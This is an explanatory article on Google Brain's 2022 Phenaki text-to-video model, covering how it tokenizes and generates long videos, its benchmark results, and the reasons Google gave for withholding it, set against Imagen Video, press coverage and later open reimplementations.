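# Google's Phenaki text-to-video model and the decision not to release it (2022)

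## How Phenaki was announced and how it makes a video

Phenaki is a text-to-video model, a program that generates video from a written description called a prompt. Researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, built it in 2022 with two interns from the University of Michigan and University College London. Phenaki turns a series of prompts, roughly one per scene, into one continuous video that can run for minutes. The models that Meta and another Google team presented in the same weeks produced clips of a few seconds. Google published a paper about Phenaki and a set of sample videos, but did not release the trained model, the code, the training data or an interactive public demo. The researchers explained why in an ethics statement at the end of the paper, chiefly citing the risk of fake videos and problems with the training data.

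The Phenaki paper first circulated anonymously because it had been submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference that hides authors' identities from reviewers. ICLR's *Call For Papers* set the deadline at 28 September 2022 and barred links that would identify the authors. On 29 September, Meta AI's *Introducing Make-A-Video* (2022) presented Meta's own text-to-video model. The Phenaki paper began to spread online the same day, according to The Decoder's *Phenaki*, an early news report. The conference deadline probably explains why both appeared then. Ars Technica added Phenaki to its story on Meta's model, *Meta announces Make-A-Video, which generates video from text*, noting that Phenaki apparently made low-resolution videos several minutes long and that its authors were anonymous for now.

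The anonymous version already included the decision not to release the model, and The Decoder reported it. For about a week, readers knew that somebody was withholding a video model but not that it was Google. A preprint naming all nine authors followed on 5 October. Jonathan Ho, the lead author of Google's other new video model, Imagen Video, confirmed on Twitter that Phenaki was also a Google project, The Decoder reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also tweeted about the two models as Google AI's work. Later that month, the newsletter Synthedia quoted Pichai's tweet but still called Phenaki "a bit of a mystery" and wondered whether it might be a separate company in which Google had invested. The early disclosure broke no rule, since ICLR lets authors post preprints during review. The conference made its decisions in January 2023 and published the paper for its meeting of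 1 to 5 May.

### Compressing frames into tokens

The researchers trained Phenaki on clips of eleven frames, each 128 by 128 pixels. Even a clip that small holds about 540,000 colour values. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models, relates the elements of a sequence to one another, and the computation this requires grows steeply with the length of the sequence. Phenaki therefore generates tokens rather than pixels. Each token is one of 8,192 fixed codes, and a decoder turns the tokens into frames.

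Villegas, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Phenaki* that most earlier text-to-video models encoded each frame separately, like a photograph. This works for videos of any length, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so most of the tokens are repetitive. Other encoders used fewer tokens by also compressing across time, but they worked only for clips of one fixed length. The team designed a compressor called C-ViViT to reduce the number of tokens without fixing the video's length.

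C-ViViT cuts the first frame into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. It takes the remaining frames in pairs and cuts each pair into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and 2 frames deep, again 256 per pair. Every patch or block becomes a vector, a list of numbers. Several transformer layers then mix information among all the patches of the same moment. Further layers mix information across time, but a patch receives information from earlier frames and never from later ones (causal attention). Finally, C-ViViT finds the entry E_i nearest to each vector z in a codebook of 8,192 learned vectors, meaning the one for which ‖z − E_i‖² is smallest. The entry's number i is the token.

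The decoder runs the compressor's steps in reverse. The researchers trained the two together by having them reproduce real videos. They penalized differences between the copy and the original, both in pixels and in the features that image and video recognition networks extract. They also penalized any flaw that let another network tell the copy from real footage.

C-ViViT encodes eleven frames as one single frame and five pairs, with 256 tokens for each, so it needs 6 × 256 = 1,536 tokens, or about 140 per frame. A coder that treats frames one by one needs 256 tokens per frame, or 2,560 for ten frames.

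Because Phenaki encodes the first frame on its own and lets information flow only forward in time, it can treat a still image as a one-frame video. The researchers could therefore train the same model on captioned pictures as well as captioned videos, and it could learn styles, such as pencil drawing, that were missing from the videos. The design also lets a user supply the opening frames and have the model continue from them. *ARSS* (2025), a later method for generating new views of a scene from a single picture, also uses a causal video tokenizer that leaves the first frame uncompressed in time, and it conditions everything after that frame on the frame's tokens.

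### Filling in the tokens from a prompt

A second network produces the tokens from text. T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained earlier, first converts the prompt into vectors. A masked transformer then predicts the video tokens with those vectors as a guide. "Masked" refers to the training method, which the authors took over from MaskGIT, an image generator. For each training clip they drew a random proportion between 0 and 1, hid that share of the clip's tokens behind a placeholder, and trained the network to recover them from the visible tokens and the text. In symbols, training minimizes

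L = −Σ log p(a_i | a_visible, p),

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i, a_i is the correct token at position i, a_visible stands for the tokens left in view and p for the encoded prompt. The loss is small when the network gives the correct tokens a high probability.

To generate a clip, Phenaki starts with all 1,536 token positions hidden. It predicts them all at once, keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest. It then predicts the hidden tokens again, with the kept ones as additional context. After 12 to 48 steps, no positions remain hidden, and the decoder turns the tokens into frames. More steps generally give better quality, and the videos in the paper used 48. Most competing models of the time predicted tokens one after another, which would take 1,536 steps for a clip of this size and more with every added frame.

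Another setting, the strength of classifier-free guidance, controls how closely the video follows the prompt. During training, the researchers left out the text a tenth of the time, so the network also learned to predict tokens without a prompt. During generation, the model can compare its predictions with and without the text and amplify the difference. Stronger guidance makes the video follow the prompt more closely.

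### From a one-second clip to a two-minute story

The process described so far produces a clip of 1.4 seconds at 8 frames a second. To make a longer video, Phenaki repeatedly takes the last few frames it has generated, typically five, uses them as the fixed beginning of a new clip, and generates the rest from either the same prompt or the next one in the story.

Before each extension, Phenaki decodes the tokens it has just produced into frames and encodes the last five again with C-ViViT. It cannot reuse the existing tokens because Villegas and colleagues trained the masked transformer on sequences in which the first 256 tokens always describe a single frame and all later ones describe pairs. The tokens at the end of a finished clip all describe pairs. Encoding the last five frames again makes the earliest of them the opening frame, which gets its own 256 tokens.

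A two-minute video would take 160 rounds of generation if every round used the eleven-frame window from training and carried over five frames. At 8 frames a second, the video has 960 frames. The first round would supply 11 of them, and each extension would add six more, or three quarters of a second, so the remaining 949 would need 159 extensions. At 48 steps a round, that makes 7,680 passes through the transformer. Predicting the same tokens one at a time would take more than 120,000.

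The researchers' best-known sample is about that long. Its 23 prompts start with "Lots of traffic in futuristic city", move through scenes with a spaceship, an astronaut and a blue fish, and end with a lion in a dark suit in an office. On the assumptions above, each prompt would cover about seven rounds, or five seconds. The real figures may differ, because the project page, Google Research's *Phenaki*, attributes the video to an older version of the model. The same page has a video of 2 minutes 28 seconds, made from 19 prompts that change the scene in small steps. The writers moved from a motorcycle on a busy street to a motorcycle on a road in the woods, and they inserted the prompt "The backyard becomes empty" before replacing an elephant in a backyard with a robot.

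The user decides how long a Phenaki video is, and the model has no learned sense of when an action is over. *BioVid* (2026), a paper on generating videos of animal behaviour, contrasts Phenaki, whose videos grow longer because the story has more stages or someone keeps extending them, with its own method, which aims to learn from footage how long a behaviour lasts.

### Scale and results

The full model has 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. CogVideo, a text-to-video model from earlier in 2022, has 9 billion. Villegas and colleagues trained Phenaki on about 15 million captioned video clips and a much larger number of captioned images. The version that made the paper's sample videos took less than five days to train. At two bytes per parameter, Phenaki's transformer would fit in a file of about 3.6 gigabytes. Anyone who has such a file, called a checkpoint or the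 weights, can run the model without the developer's involvement or knowledge.

The authors noted that there was no established benchmark for text-to-video models, and they relied mostly on measures of statistical resemblance. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, using features extracted by a recognition network. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) does the same for whole clips, so it also accounts for motion. Video FID, used in some older comparisons, is a similar measure. Lower scores are better on all three.

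| Test | Measure | Phenaki | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, Kinetics-400 | Video FID | 3.84 | 7.05 (NÜWA) |
| Text to video, Kinetics-400 | Image FID | 37.74 | 28.46 (NÜWA) |
| Reconstruction, Moments in Time | FVD | 65.78 | 166.6 (best per-frame coder) |
| Reconstruction, Moments in Time | FID | 4.5 | 3.4 (best per-frame coder) |
| Continuing a given clip, Kinetics-600 | FVD | 36.4 | 16.2 (best model listed) |

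Kinetics-400 is a collection of short clips of human actions. The figures for the rival model come from *NÜWA* (2021), and its developers had fine-tuned that model (trained it further) on this collection. Phenaki was not fine-tuned on it, and for fairness its developers used a smaller version with 0.9 billion parameters, the same size as NÜWA. Halving the video FID under those conditions is a good result, but a partial one. Phenaki did worse on individual frames, and the comparison leaves out the measures *NÜWA* used to judge whether a video matched its text, such as the share of generated videos that a classifier assigned to the right action (77.9% for NÜWA). Phenaki's developers claimed only comparable quality. *Long-Form Videos from Text Stories*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, misprints the figure 3.84 as 3.48.

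The reconstruction test evaluates the compressor alone by encoding real clips, decoding them, and measuring how far the copies differ from the originals. Phenaki's compressor again reproduced single frames slightly less well than the best per-frame coder, but it reproduced motion far better and used 40% fewer tokens. This is expected from a design that gives up some detail in each picture to model the change between pictures.

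The benchmark closest to how Phenaki extends a story is continuing a clip from five given frames, though the researchers trained a separate version without text for it. Phenaki placed fifth of the ten models they listed, well ahead of CogVideo, which scored 109.2, and well behind the leading diffusion model. Its advantage over its contemporaries therefore came more from its design, which took little enough computation to extend a video many times and could follow a new prompt each time, than from the quality of any one continuation.

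### Limits that bear on misuse

Phenaki generates video at 128 by 128 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail. A full high-definition frame has more than 120 times as many pixels. A video that small wouldn't pass for a news broadcast, but super-resolution models, which turn a small video into a larger, sharper one, already existed. Google Research put both of its two-minute samples through one.

Long videos also change in ways that real footage does not. When the prompt switches from a teddy bear to a panda, the bear melts into the panda; Villegas and colleagues observed that the model usually takes the shortest path from one prompt to the next. *Long-Form Videos from Text Stories* pointed out that the lion in the office looks different at the end of its scene than at the beginning. Such drift is likely because each round shares only five frames, about 0.6 seconds, with the one before. Apart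 from the prompt, the model has nothing else to work from, so it has to reinvent a face or a room that leaves the picture for longer than that. This was a serious obstacle for anyone hoping to fake a long recording of a particular person or place, but it matters much less for a clip of a second or two.

Phenaki can also make short clips from a photograph, which is its most sensitive ability. Because C-ViViT encodes the first frame separately, a user can supply a photograph as that frame and animate it with a prompt. The researchers tried this with pictures they had taken on their own phones, which were not in the training data, and reported coherent videos that followed the text. The samples on the original demo site, *Phenaki*, animate a cat, but the procedure is the same for any photograph, including a portrait of a real person.

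## The reasons Google gave for withholding Phenaki

In the ethics statement at the end of the October 2022 preprint of the Phenaki paper, Villegas and colleagues gave two reasons for not releasing the model: people could use it to make fake videos, and some of its training images were violent or pornographic. In the version that ICLR published in 2023, they added that the ownership of some training material was unclear. Both versions give the same decision and the same list of things to do before a release.

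### Fake videos of real people

The statement begins with the benefits. The researchers expected that many of Phenaki's videos would not match what the user had in mind, but argued that even one that did would save the user a lot of time, because the model works so quickly. They called the potential for harm the "flip-side" of this speed and ease of use. People could use such a system to make "maliciously fake content" and spread it more easily. The researchers thought this would be particularly harmful if the videos showed someone without their knowledge or consent. Such videos are commonly called deepfakes, though the statement does not use that word.

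They also acknowledged that Phenaki's videos were "not yet indistinguishable from real videos", but thought that reaching this standard for a specific set of samples was "within the realm of possibility, even today". A forger needs only one convincing clip, and could generate a hundred versions of a scene to find it.

Super-resolution could make up for the small size of Phenaki's videos. *Realistic video generation from open-domain textual descriptions*, an early version of Google Research's project page, describes passing Phenaki's output and the prompt to Imagen Video, which enlarged the video. The published example shows a penguin riding a yellow surfboard. Google was also withholding Imagen Video, so outsiders would have needed another super-resolution model.

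All of this makes misuse plausible, but the researchers reported no experiment on whether viewers could tell Phenaki's videos from real ones, and no attempt to depict a particular person. For short clips, the case for caution was stronger than the one they made, because their ethics statement leaves out the animation of photographs, the most direct way to make a video of somebody without their consent. A photograph supplies the person's face, whereas a text prompt works only if the model has already learned what the person looks like.

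### Violent and pornographic training images

Villegas and colleagues wrote that Phenaki, like the image generators DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti, had learned from datasets known to contain undesirable biases. They said LAION-400M in particular contained violence, pornography and gore. Their main image and video datasets had very little of this, according to the paper, but they had also added LAION-400M and "observed better results". They were already training another version of Phenaki on datasets that minimized such problems. The Decoder reported these admissions when the paper was still anonymous, so they were not a later response to criticism of Google.

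LAION-400M is a public collection of about 414 million images with captions. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *LAION-400M* that they built it as a community effort because no public dataset was large enough to train models such as OpenAI's CLIP and DALL-E from scratch. They took the images from a huge archive of web pages, along with their alt text, the descriptions that websites can attach to pictures for blind visitors. They then used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, to remove every pair that scored below 0.3.

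Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, audited the collection soon after its release. They began with a search portal that the LAION team had put online, where ordinary words such as "Asian", "Aunty" and "Latina" brought up pictures from pornographic websites. Their searches also turned up explicit rape scenes and doctored images of female celebrities.

The search software might have caused these results, so the auditors also checked the captions and web addresses directly. They found 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. In 34.1% of these, the caption or address also contained a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex" and "rape". The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun". The LAION team had estimated that less than 1% of the images in the whole collection were unsuitable, but its automatic label was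 unreliable, marking only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" pairs as unsuitable.

These percentages do not describe LAION-400M as a whole. The three words produced about 89,000 matches among 414 million pairs, and the auditors chose them because searches for them had repeatedly turned up pornography. The word list was also crude, since it included "adult" and "hot", and a simple text match for "hot" could pick up "photo" or "hotel". The retrieved pictures are better evidence than the counts because they show that the material was in the collection, though not how much there was.

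Birhane and colleagues also showed that the CLIP filter could score offensive captions higher than accurate ones. For a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.3, the filter would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the sexist one.

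The audit came out a year before the Phenaki preprint. The preprint mentions the problems with LAION-400M without citing the audit, and the ICLR version adds the citation.

### Whether Phenaki needed LAION-400M

The researchers' only stated reason for using the dataset was that it improved results. The main model's training data was 80% videos, 10% LAION-400M, and 10% an unnamed set of about 50 million captioned images. Training ran for a million steps with 512 examples each. If the percentages refer to examples, Phenaki trained on about 51 million LAION pairs, or at most an eighth of the collection.

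The researchers compared three mixtures of training data to find out how much images helped. The CLIP score in the table measures how well the result matches the prompt, and higher is better, unlike with FVD and FID.

| Training data | Video: FVD | Video: CLIP score | Still image: FID | Still image: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 168.9 | 0.298 | 53.9 | 0.240 |
| 80% videos, 20% images | 198.4 | 0.303 | 29.4 | 0.289 |
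| 50% videos, 50% images | 239.7 | 0.302 | 30.5 | 0.287 |

Raising the share of images from zero to half worsened FVD from 168.9 to 239.7, so the videos resembled real footage less. It also improved the FID for still images from 53.9 to 30.5. The first 20% of images brought all of that improvement, and adding more only made the videos worse.

The comparison does not show what LAION-400M contributed, because the researchers varied the total share of images and not their source. They reported no version trained on only the videos and the other 50 million images, which they would have needed to isolate LAION's effect. Their test also favored training on LAION, because it compared the model's still images with about 40,000 pictures from LAION-400M itself. A model trained on LAION could score well partly by making typical LAION pictures. The CLIP score has a similar weakness, since CLIP was used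 to select the LAION pairs.

The team evidently did not consider LAION-400M indispensable, since it was already training a cleaner version. The original demo site also let visitors choose words from a menu to see clips of an astronaut, all from "a model trained only on videos". That model had not used LAION-400M, which contains only still images, yet Google did not release it either. LAION's violent and pornographic images therefore cannot have been the whole reason for withholding Phenaki, whereas the danger of fake videos applies to both models.

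### Copyright, a reason added later

The ICLR version adds a paragraph just before the decision. In it, Villegas and colleagues wrote that public collections of images and videos may contain works whose ownership is unclear or impossible to verify. They said this applied to Phenaki because part of its training set came from LAION-400M. Given the public debate about how research on generative models should treat potentially copyrighted works, they wrote, they were "taking a conservative stance by not releasing the trained checkpoints".

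As Birhane and colleagues had pointed out, the LAION team published LAION-400M under a licence with few restrictions but stated on its website that the images "are under their copyright". This left anyone who trained a model on the images to work out whether doing so was lawful. Birhane and colleagues added that the people in the pictures had not consented and did not know that researchers were using their likenesses, a problem that a copyright licence would not have solved.

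The new paragraph shows that safety was not the only reason for withholding Phenaki, at least by the time of publication. Ownership is also the only concern that the researchers tied to a specific item, the checkpoints. They said only that fake videos and problematic data "contribute to" the overall decision. They had announced the same decision in October 2022 without mentioning ownership. The two texts don't show whether they had worried about copyright from the start and left it out, or whether the debate gave them another reason to keep to a decision they had already made.

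A third possibility is that the conference prompted the change. ICLR reported that in its 2023 ethics review, program chairs went through 190 flagged papers. If authors had no legitimate right to use their data, the case went to senior chairs and the conference's legal team. Papers about generative models stayed with the program chairs if nobody was deploying the model and it posed no immediate harm; otherwise they went to an ethics committee. Five papers had to address ethical concerns before ICLR would fully accept them. ICLR did not name any of the papers in its report, so it is unclear whether Phenaki was flagged.

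### Models, code, data and demo

The researchers gave the same overall explanation for withholding all four items, but their reasons support some of these choices much better than others.

The case for withholding is strongest for the trained models. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take them back or enforce filters. Birhane and colleagues noted that large networks memorize some training examples, even ones that occur only once, and they asked whether people could use weights to smuggle illegal images past detection systems. A model may also reproduce copyrighted pictures it has memorized.

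An interactive demo keeps the weights on Google's servers. Google could check every prompt and video, limit how much each person generates, and shut the service down if something went wrong. The risk of misuse is a good argument against an unfiltered demo, but a weaker argument against a tightly restricted demo. Some people not listed as authors did use Phenaki. On the project page, Google Research thanked "our artist friends" Irina Blok and Alonso Martinez for exploring the system and making some of the videos shown there.

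The ethics statement offers the least support for withholding the code. The code contains no training images, so LAION's pornography and unclear ownership are not reasons to keep the code private. It could help someone build a similar model for making fake videos, but they would still need millions of captioned clips and a lot of computing power. The researchers had also published much of the method in the paper, including the number of layers, the learning rates and the training formulas. Keeping the code private would slow an imitator somewhat, but also make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

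LAION-400M was already public, so Google could withhold only the rest of the training data, about 15 million video clips and 50 million images. The researchers said their main datasets contained very little violence or pornography, which weakens the case for withholding them because of such content. Unclear ownership is a better reason, because publishing the data could mean distributing other people's work, but the researchers explicitly gave this reason only for withholding the checkpoints.

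Withholding the data and the models also hinders safety research. Outsiders cannot verify that Google's other datasets are as clean as the researchers said. Birhane and colleagues could audit LAION-400M only because its makers had published it. They gave the makers credit for this, but thought the unrestricted release did more harm than good and suggested a restricted research licence as a possible compromise. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit of hateful content in LAION-400M and a larger successor, describes growing interest in also auditing the models trained on such datasets, but nobody outside Google could audit Phenaki.

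### The conditions for a release

Villegas and colleagues wrote that they would not release Phenaki "at this time", which left room for a later release. They first wanted to focus on "better understanding of data, prompt and output filtering". This could mean understanding the data and working on two kinds of filter, or understanding three kinds: filters that remove harmful training examples, block harmful requests and stop harmful videos. They also wanted to measure the biases in Phenaki's videos more explicitly, so that they could reduce them by changing the data, the model, or the processing before and after generation.

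The researchers stated these as intentions but did not say how reliable a filter had to be, how much bias would be acceptable, who would decide, or when. The paper also includes no measurement of the model's bias. The researchers could have made a simple one by generating a few hundred videos from a prompt such as "a CEO giving a speech" and counting how many showed women. Birhane and colleagues had already used "CEO" as a search term to look for stereotypes in LAION-400M.

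Filters would also have missed some misuse. A prompt filter can block requests that name a celebrity or describe violence, but it would allow somebody to upload a photograph of a colleague and type "she smiles and waves". A filter on the finished video could detect nudity or a famous face, but not whether the person had agreed to appear.

The researchers added the copyright paragraph without adding a condition about ownership. Google's stated reason for keeping the checkpoints would therefore still have applied even if it had built good filters and measured every bias. Training without LAION-400M would have removed the specific example the researchers gave, but not necessarily the problem, since they had said that public datasets in general may contain works of unclear ownership. The ICLR version still describes the cleaner model as "currently training", as the October preprint did.

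Neither Google's project page for Phenaki nor the original demo site mentions that Google is withholding the model, and neither discusses misuse or LAION-400M. The closest the project page comes is a line in the acknowledgements, where the team thanks Sarah Laszlo and Kathy Meier-Hellstern for helping it adopt "important responsible AI practices".

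## The Imagen Video decision and how outsiders received both

On 5 October 2022, the day the Phenaki preprint appeared with its authors' names, another Google Brain team presented Imagen Video, a text-to-video model that makes shorter but much sharper videos than Phenaki. Its developers also decided not to release it, and their brief explanation got far more press attention than the one in the Phenaki paper.

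### Imagen Video and its statement

Imagen Video is a chain of seven diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can start with pure noise and turn it step by step into an image or video that fits a prompt. According to Google Research's project page, *Imagen Video*, the first model generates 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels at 3 frames a second. Of the other six models, three insert more frames and three enlarge the frames. The finished video has 128 frames of 1280 by 768 pixels, runs at 24 frames a second and lasts 5.3 seconds.

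Each of those frames has 60 times as many pixels as one of Phenaki's. However, the video cannot run longer than the 5.3 seconds spanned by the 16 tiny frames, because the later models only fill in detail.

Imagen Video's training data resembled Phenaki's. TechCrunch's *Google answers Meta’s video-generating AI with its own, dubbed Imagen Video* lists 14 million captioned videos, 60 million captioned images and LAION-400M, a scraped image collection that the Phenaki researchers also used.

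On the project page, Google Research warned that people could misuse such models to make "fake, hateful, explicit or harmful content". The team had internally tested filters on both the prompts and the finished videos. The tests suggested that filters could catch much of the explicit and violent material, but that social biases and stereotypes were harder to detect. The team would not release Imagen Video or its source code "until these concerns are mitigated".

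An output filter examines one video at a time, which is probably why bias is hard to filter. The filter can detect nudity or blood, but a single video of a male surgeon is unobjectionable. The stereotype shows only when someone generates a few hundred videos of surgeons and nearly all are men. Better filters alone would therefore not have met the team's condition.

The two decisions compare as follows:

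| | Phenaki | Imagen Video |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Fake videos, especially of people who have not consented; biased results | Fake, hateful, explicit or harmful content; biases and stereotypes |
| Data blamed | LAION-400M by name, for violence, pornography and gore; from 2023 also for unclear ownership | "Problematic data" behind the model and its text encoder; the project page names no dataset |
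| Safeguards already tried | No filters reported; a version on cleaner data in training | Filters on prompts and finished videos, in internal trials |
| Items withheld | Models, code, data and interactive demo | Model and source code |
| Conditions for release | Better understanding of data and filtering; measuring bias in order to reduce it | Mitigation of "these concerns", with no threshold |

The Phenaki researchers were more open about their data, while the Imagen Video team had done more about safeguards. It is odd that the Phenaki team listed filtering as future work when the Imagen Video team had already tried it, since the two teams knew each other well. The Imagen Video acknowledgements include Dumitru Erhan, a Phenaki author, and Sarah Laszlo, whom the Phenaki team thanked for help with responsible AI practices. A filter that rejects a violent request to one model should work on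 a similar request to the other. Phenaki poses an additional problem because a user could spread a harmful story over twenty prompts that each look innocent.

### Imagen and Make-A-Video

In May 2022, Google had already withheld Imagen, the image generator that Imagen Video builds on. On Imagen's project page, the developers cited the risk of misuse and their use of the LAION-400M dataset. They also reported early findings of bias: Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The statements about Phenaki and Imagen Video contain no comparable findings.

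The Imagen team also planned to explore a "framework for responsible externalization" that would weigh the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access. Google Research left this plan out of the Imagen Video page five months later.

Meta held back Make-A-Video in September 2022 for similar reasons but raised the prospect of a demo, according to The Decoder's *Imagen Video*. Meta also put up a form where people could register interest, and TechCrunch noted that Google would offer nothing similar. The form made Meta look more open, but filling it in did not give anyone access to the model.

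### The joint demonstration of November 2022

On 2 November, Google presented videos made with both models at AI@, an event in New York. Phenaki generated the stories, and Imagen Video enlarged them from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512 pixels, according to Google's press page for the event. One 45-second story followed a blue balloon through a park until it met a giraffe, according to Gizmodo's *From Generative Images and Video to Responsible AI* (2022).

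Google kept both models closed. Douglas Eck, a research director at Google Brain, spoke about how filmmakers might use the technology and about Google's approach to releasing its image generators, which VentureBeat described as "cautious, slow" compared with that of its competitors. Axios' *Unleash all this creativity* (2022) reported that Sundar Pichai, in a recorded message, called AI the most profound technology Google was working on but said "these are still early days". Pichai also said that Google's AI principles put people's safety and privacy above everything else. Marian Croak, who led Google's research on responsible AI, warned that mistakes could be "very destructive". As reported, none of these remarks included a reason specific to the video models or a release date for them.

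Google did slightly loosen its restrictions on Imagen that day, announcing two games for AI Test Kitchen, an app in which the public could try experimental systems. Players would use Imagen to build themed cities from keywords or design friendly monsters. The Decoder's *Text to coherent HD video* suggested that this might be a change of strategy, which would make commercial sense given the success of rival image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

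Imagen was also trained on LAION-400M, so Google evidently did not think the dataset ruled out all public use. Google could have offered Phenaki as it did Imagen, with a fixed menu of animals and places. Cost may have been an obstacle, since generating video takes a lot of computing power.

Eck was more forthcoming in *An overview of Generative AI*, a talk recorded in August 2023 (Eck, 2024). Asked about generators that imitate artists, Eck gave two reasons for Google's caution. One was that a large company faces lawsuits and other business risks. The other was ethical, as the researchers cared about harm and did not feel they "had the right story around the data sets". Eck also said that four members of the Imagen team had left to found a startup because they wanted their work to reach the public. Eck said it had been hard to watch Google move slowly, but that the slower pace was welcome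 in the end.

Eck's answer is good evidence that legal risk influenced Google's general approach, and it fits the paragraph about ownership that the Phenaki researchers added for ICLR. It is weaker evidence about Phenaki, because he was responding to a question about art and looking back after Google had come under pressure to release more.

Meanwhile, people at Google went on using Phenaki. Eck said that Irina Blok, the designer who made the balloon story, had since produced a film of about three minutes that he hoped to show "someday". Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, had presented both video models among the company's 2022 advances. In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Dean (2023) wrote that Google carefully considered harmful and fake content "when deciding when and how to deploy" such models. The wording suggests that Google expected to release them eventually.

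### An unreleased model on 60 Minutes

In April 2023, the American television programme 60 Minutes reported on Google's AI work. CBS News' *Google unveils never-before-seen text-to-video AI tool* advertised the tool without naming it. In a preview, Google vice president Eli Collins used an unreleased text-to-video model to generate a golden retriever with wings, according to a transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube. The text of the main broadcast, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly*, does not mention this demonstration or Phenaki.

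Two technology sites identified the tool as Phenaki in articles about an additional online clip, 60 Minutes Overtime: Android Authority, in *Here's Google's new AI video generator* (2023), and Neowin, in *Google shows off upcoming text-to-video AI program on 60 Minutes Overtime*. Both found the animation crude and reported that the tool would not generate people, a limit meant to prevent deepfakes.

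If so, Google had added a restriction that addressed the main concern in Phenaki's ethics statement. The model itself could depict people, since its 2022 samples included an astronaut. A complete ban would also block many harmless uses, including most stories with human characters. Neither site explained how Google enforced the restriction or whether it also applied when a user supplied a photograph.

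In the main broadcast, Pichai warned that AI would make it easy to create a video of someone saying something they had never said. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought better deepfake detection software might not be enough, and that laws against making harmful deepfakes would be needed. Such laws could deter some people, but would not help a developer decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

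### Press coverage

Most of the 2022 coverage was about Imagen Video and repeated Google's reasons without examining them. Some of it was mocking. TweakTown blamed "gore, porn and racism" in the headline of *Google won't release its new AI*, and Brizuela wrote in *Google Can't Release Video-Making AI Because The Results Are Too Disgusting* that the program was producing sexual, violent and racist videos. The South African technology site Stuff joked that Google was trying to avoid "Skynet and Tay". Skynet is the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016.

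The mocking headlines emphasized the wrong problem. The Imagen Video team thought filters could remove much of the gore and pornography, and said bias was harder to solve. It had warned about what people might use the model to make, not about a model that kept producing obscene videos unprompted.

Other articles confused Google's decisions with one another. TechRadar's *Google’s new AI lets you turn words into HD videos* quoted a warning about encoded stereotypes as if it referred to Imagen Video, and Stuff did the same with a sentence about the risks of publishing code and demos. Google had written both in May about its image generator, Imagen. The photography writer Alex Baker's headline, *Google rivals Meta by releasing Imagen video, its own text-to-video AI*, wrongly described the new model as released.

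Phenaki's ethics statement drew little notice. TechCrunch devoted several paragraphs to Phenaki and reprinted the full prompt for its two-minute film, but reported only that Google was withholding Imagen Video. PetaPixel's *Google Shows Off Longer and More Coherent AI-Generated Videos* said in November that Phenaki "remains under wraps" without giving the researchers' reasons. As late as April 2023, Neowin wrote that the model had received little media attention.

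One likely cause is where Google put the two explanations. Reporters could copy the Imagen Video statement from its project page, but the Phenaki statement was at the end of a technical paper that had circulated anonymously for its first week. Very few outside reactions to the Phenaki decision are on record. The experts whom reporters quoted were discussing Imagen Video or the new video models in general, so their arguments apply to Phenaki only by extension.

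Gizmodo attributed Google's caution to "past battle scars with ethicists and regulators", an explanation Google had not given, and recalled the criticism the company had faced after firing several prominent AI researchers. This is plausible, since another scandal would have harmed Google more than it would a startup. But Gizmodo cited nobody involved in the decisions, and the Phenaki and Imagen Video teams had described specific problems with their data that would have existed regardless of Google's reputation.

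### Closed models and open ones

The most substantial objection to the secrecy came from David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. In Inverse's *Deepfakes could get super advanced (and weird) thanks to these breakthroughs*, Bau called the advances stunning even for experts. The article compared the models, whose workings outside researchers could not examine, to jewels locked in glass cases. Bau then said that "the combination of these two things" seemed "a fragile and undesirable situation". The article did not specify the two things, but the context suggests Bau meant the models' power and their inaccessibility.

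Henry Ajder, a consultant who researches deepfakes, was more worried about open models. Anyone could download the image generator Stable Diffusion, run it on a good gaming computer and remove its filters. Inverse gave the examples of bullies making videos of classmates and abusers making explicit clips of former partners. Ajder said that once everyone can use such tools, "it's no longer just the celebrities that are being targeted", and called moderation the biggest challenge.

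Ajder's argument is a stronger case for withholding the weights than the one in the Phenaki paper, because a student may have nobody to turn to, while a celebrity can hire lawyers and publicly deny that a video is real.

A public demo would not have answered Bau's objection. Outsiders could have used it to count stereotypes or test the filters, but studying how a network works requires its weights, which Ajder feared making public. Google could have let selected researchers study the weights under contract or on its own premises. This would have carried some risk of a leak, but far less risk than a public download.

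The urgency of these concerns depended on how soon the videos would become convincing. Ajder thought realistic fake video was still some way off. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta, who had seen Imagen Video's samples, told TechCrunch that text-to-video was "still unsolved" and unlikely to match the best image generators soon. According to The Decoder, Alonso Martinez, who worked on Phenaki, predicted in November 2022 that a major television show would be made entirely with similar techniques in about two years. The Phenaki researchers had used a lower standard in their ethics statement, considering only whether a few selected samples could pass as real.

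The Phenaki team thanked two "artist friends", Martinez and Blok, for exploring the system. Even these testers were not independent of Google, since The Decoder described Martinez as a Google researcher and Eck spoke of Blok as a designer on the company's own team.

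## What later releases show about the 2022 conditions

### Rebuilding Phenaki from the paper

Google kept Phenaki's code private, but other programmers wrote their own from the paper by Villegas and colleagues. A developer known as lucidrains published a free version called phenaki-pytorch. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, sponsored the work. The package includes the compressor, the masked transformer and the procedure for extending a video from its last frames. It adds an optional network that chooses which tokens to hide and predict again.

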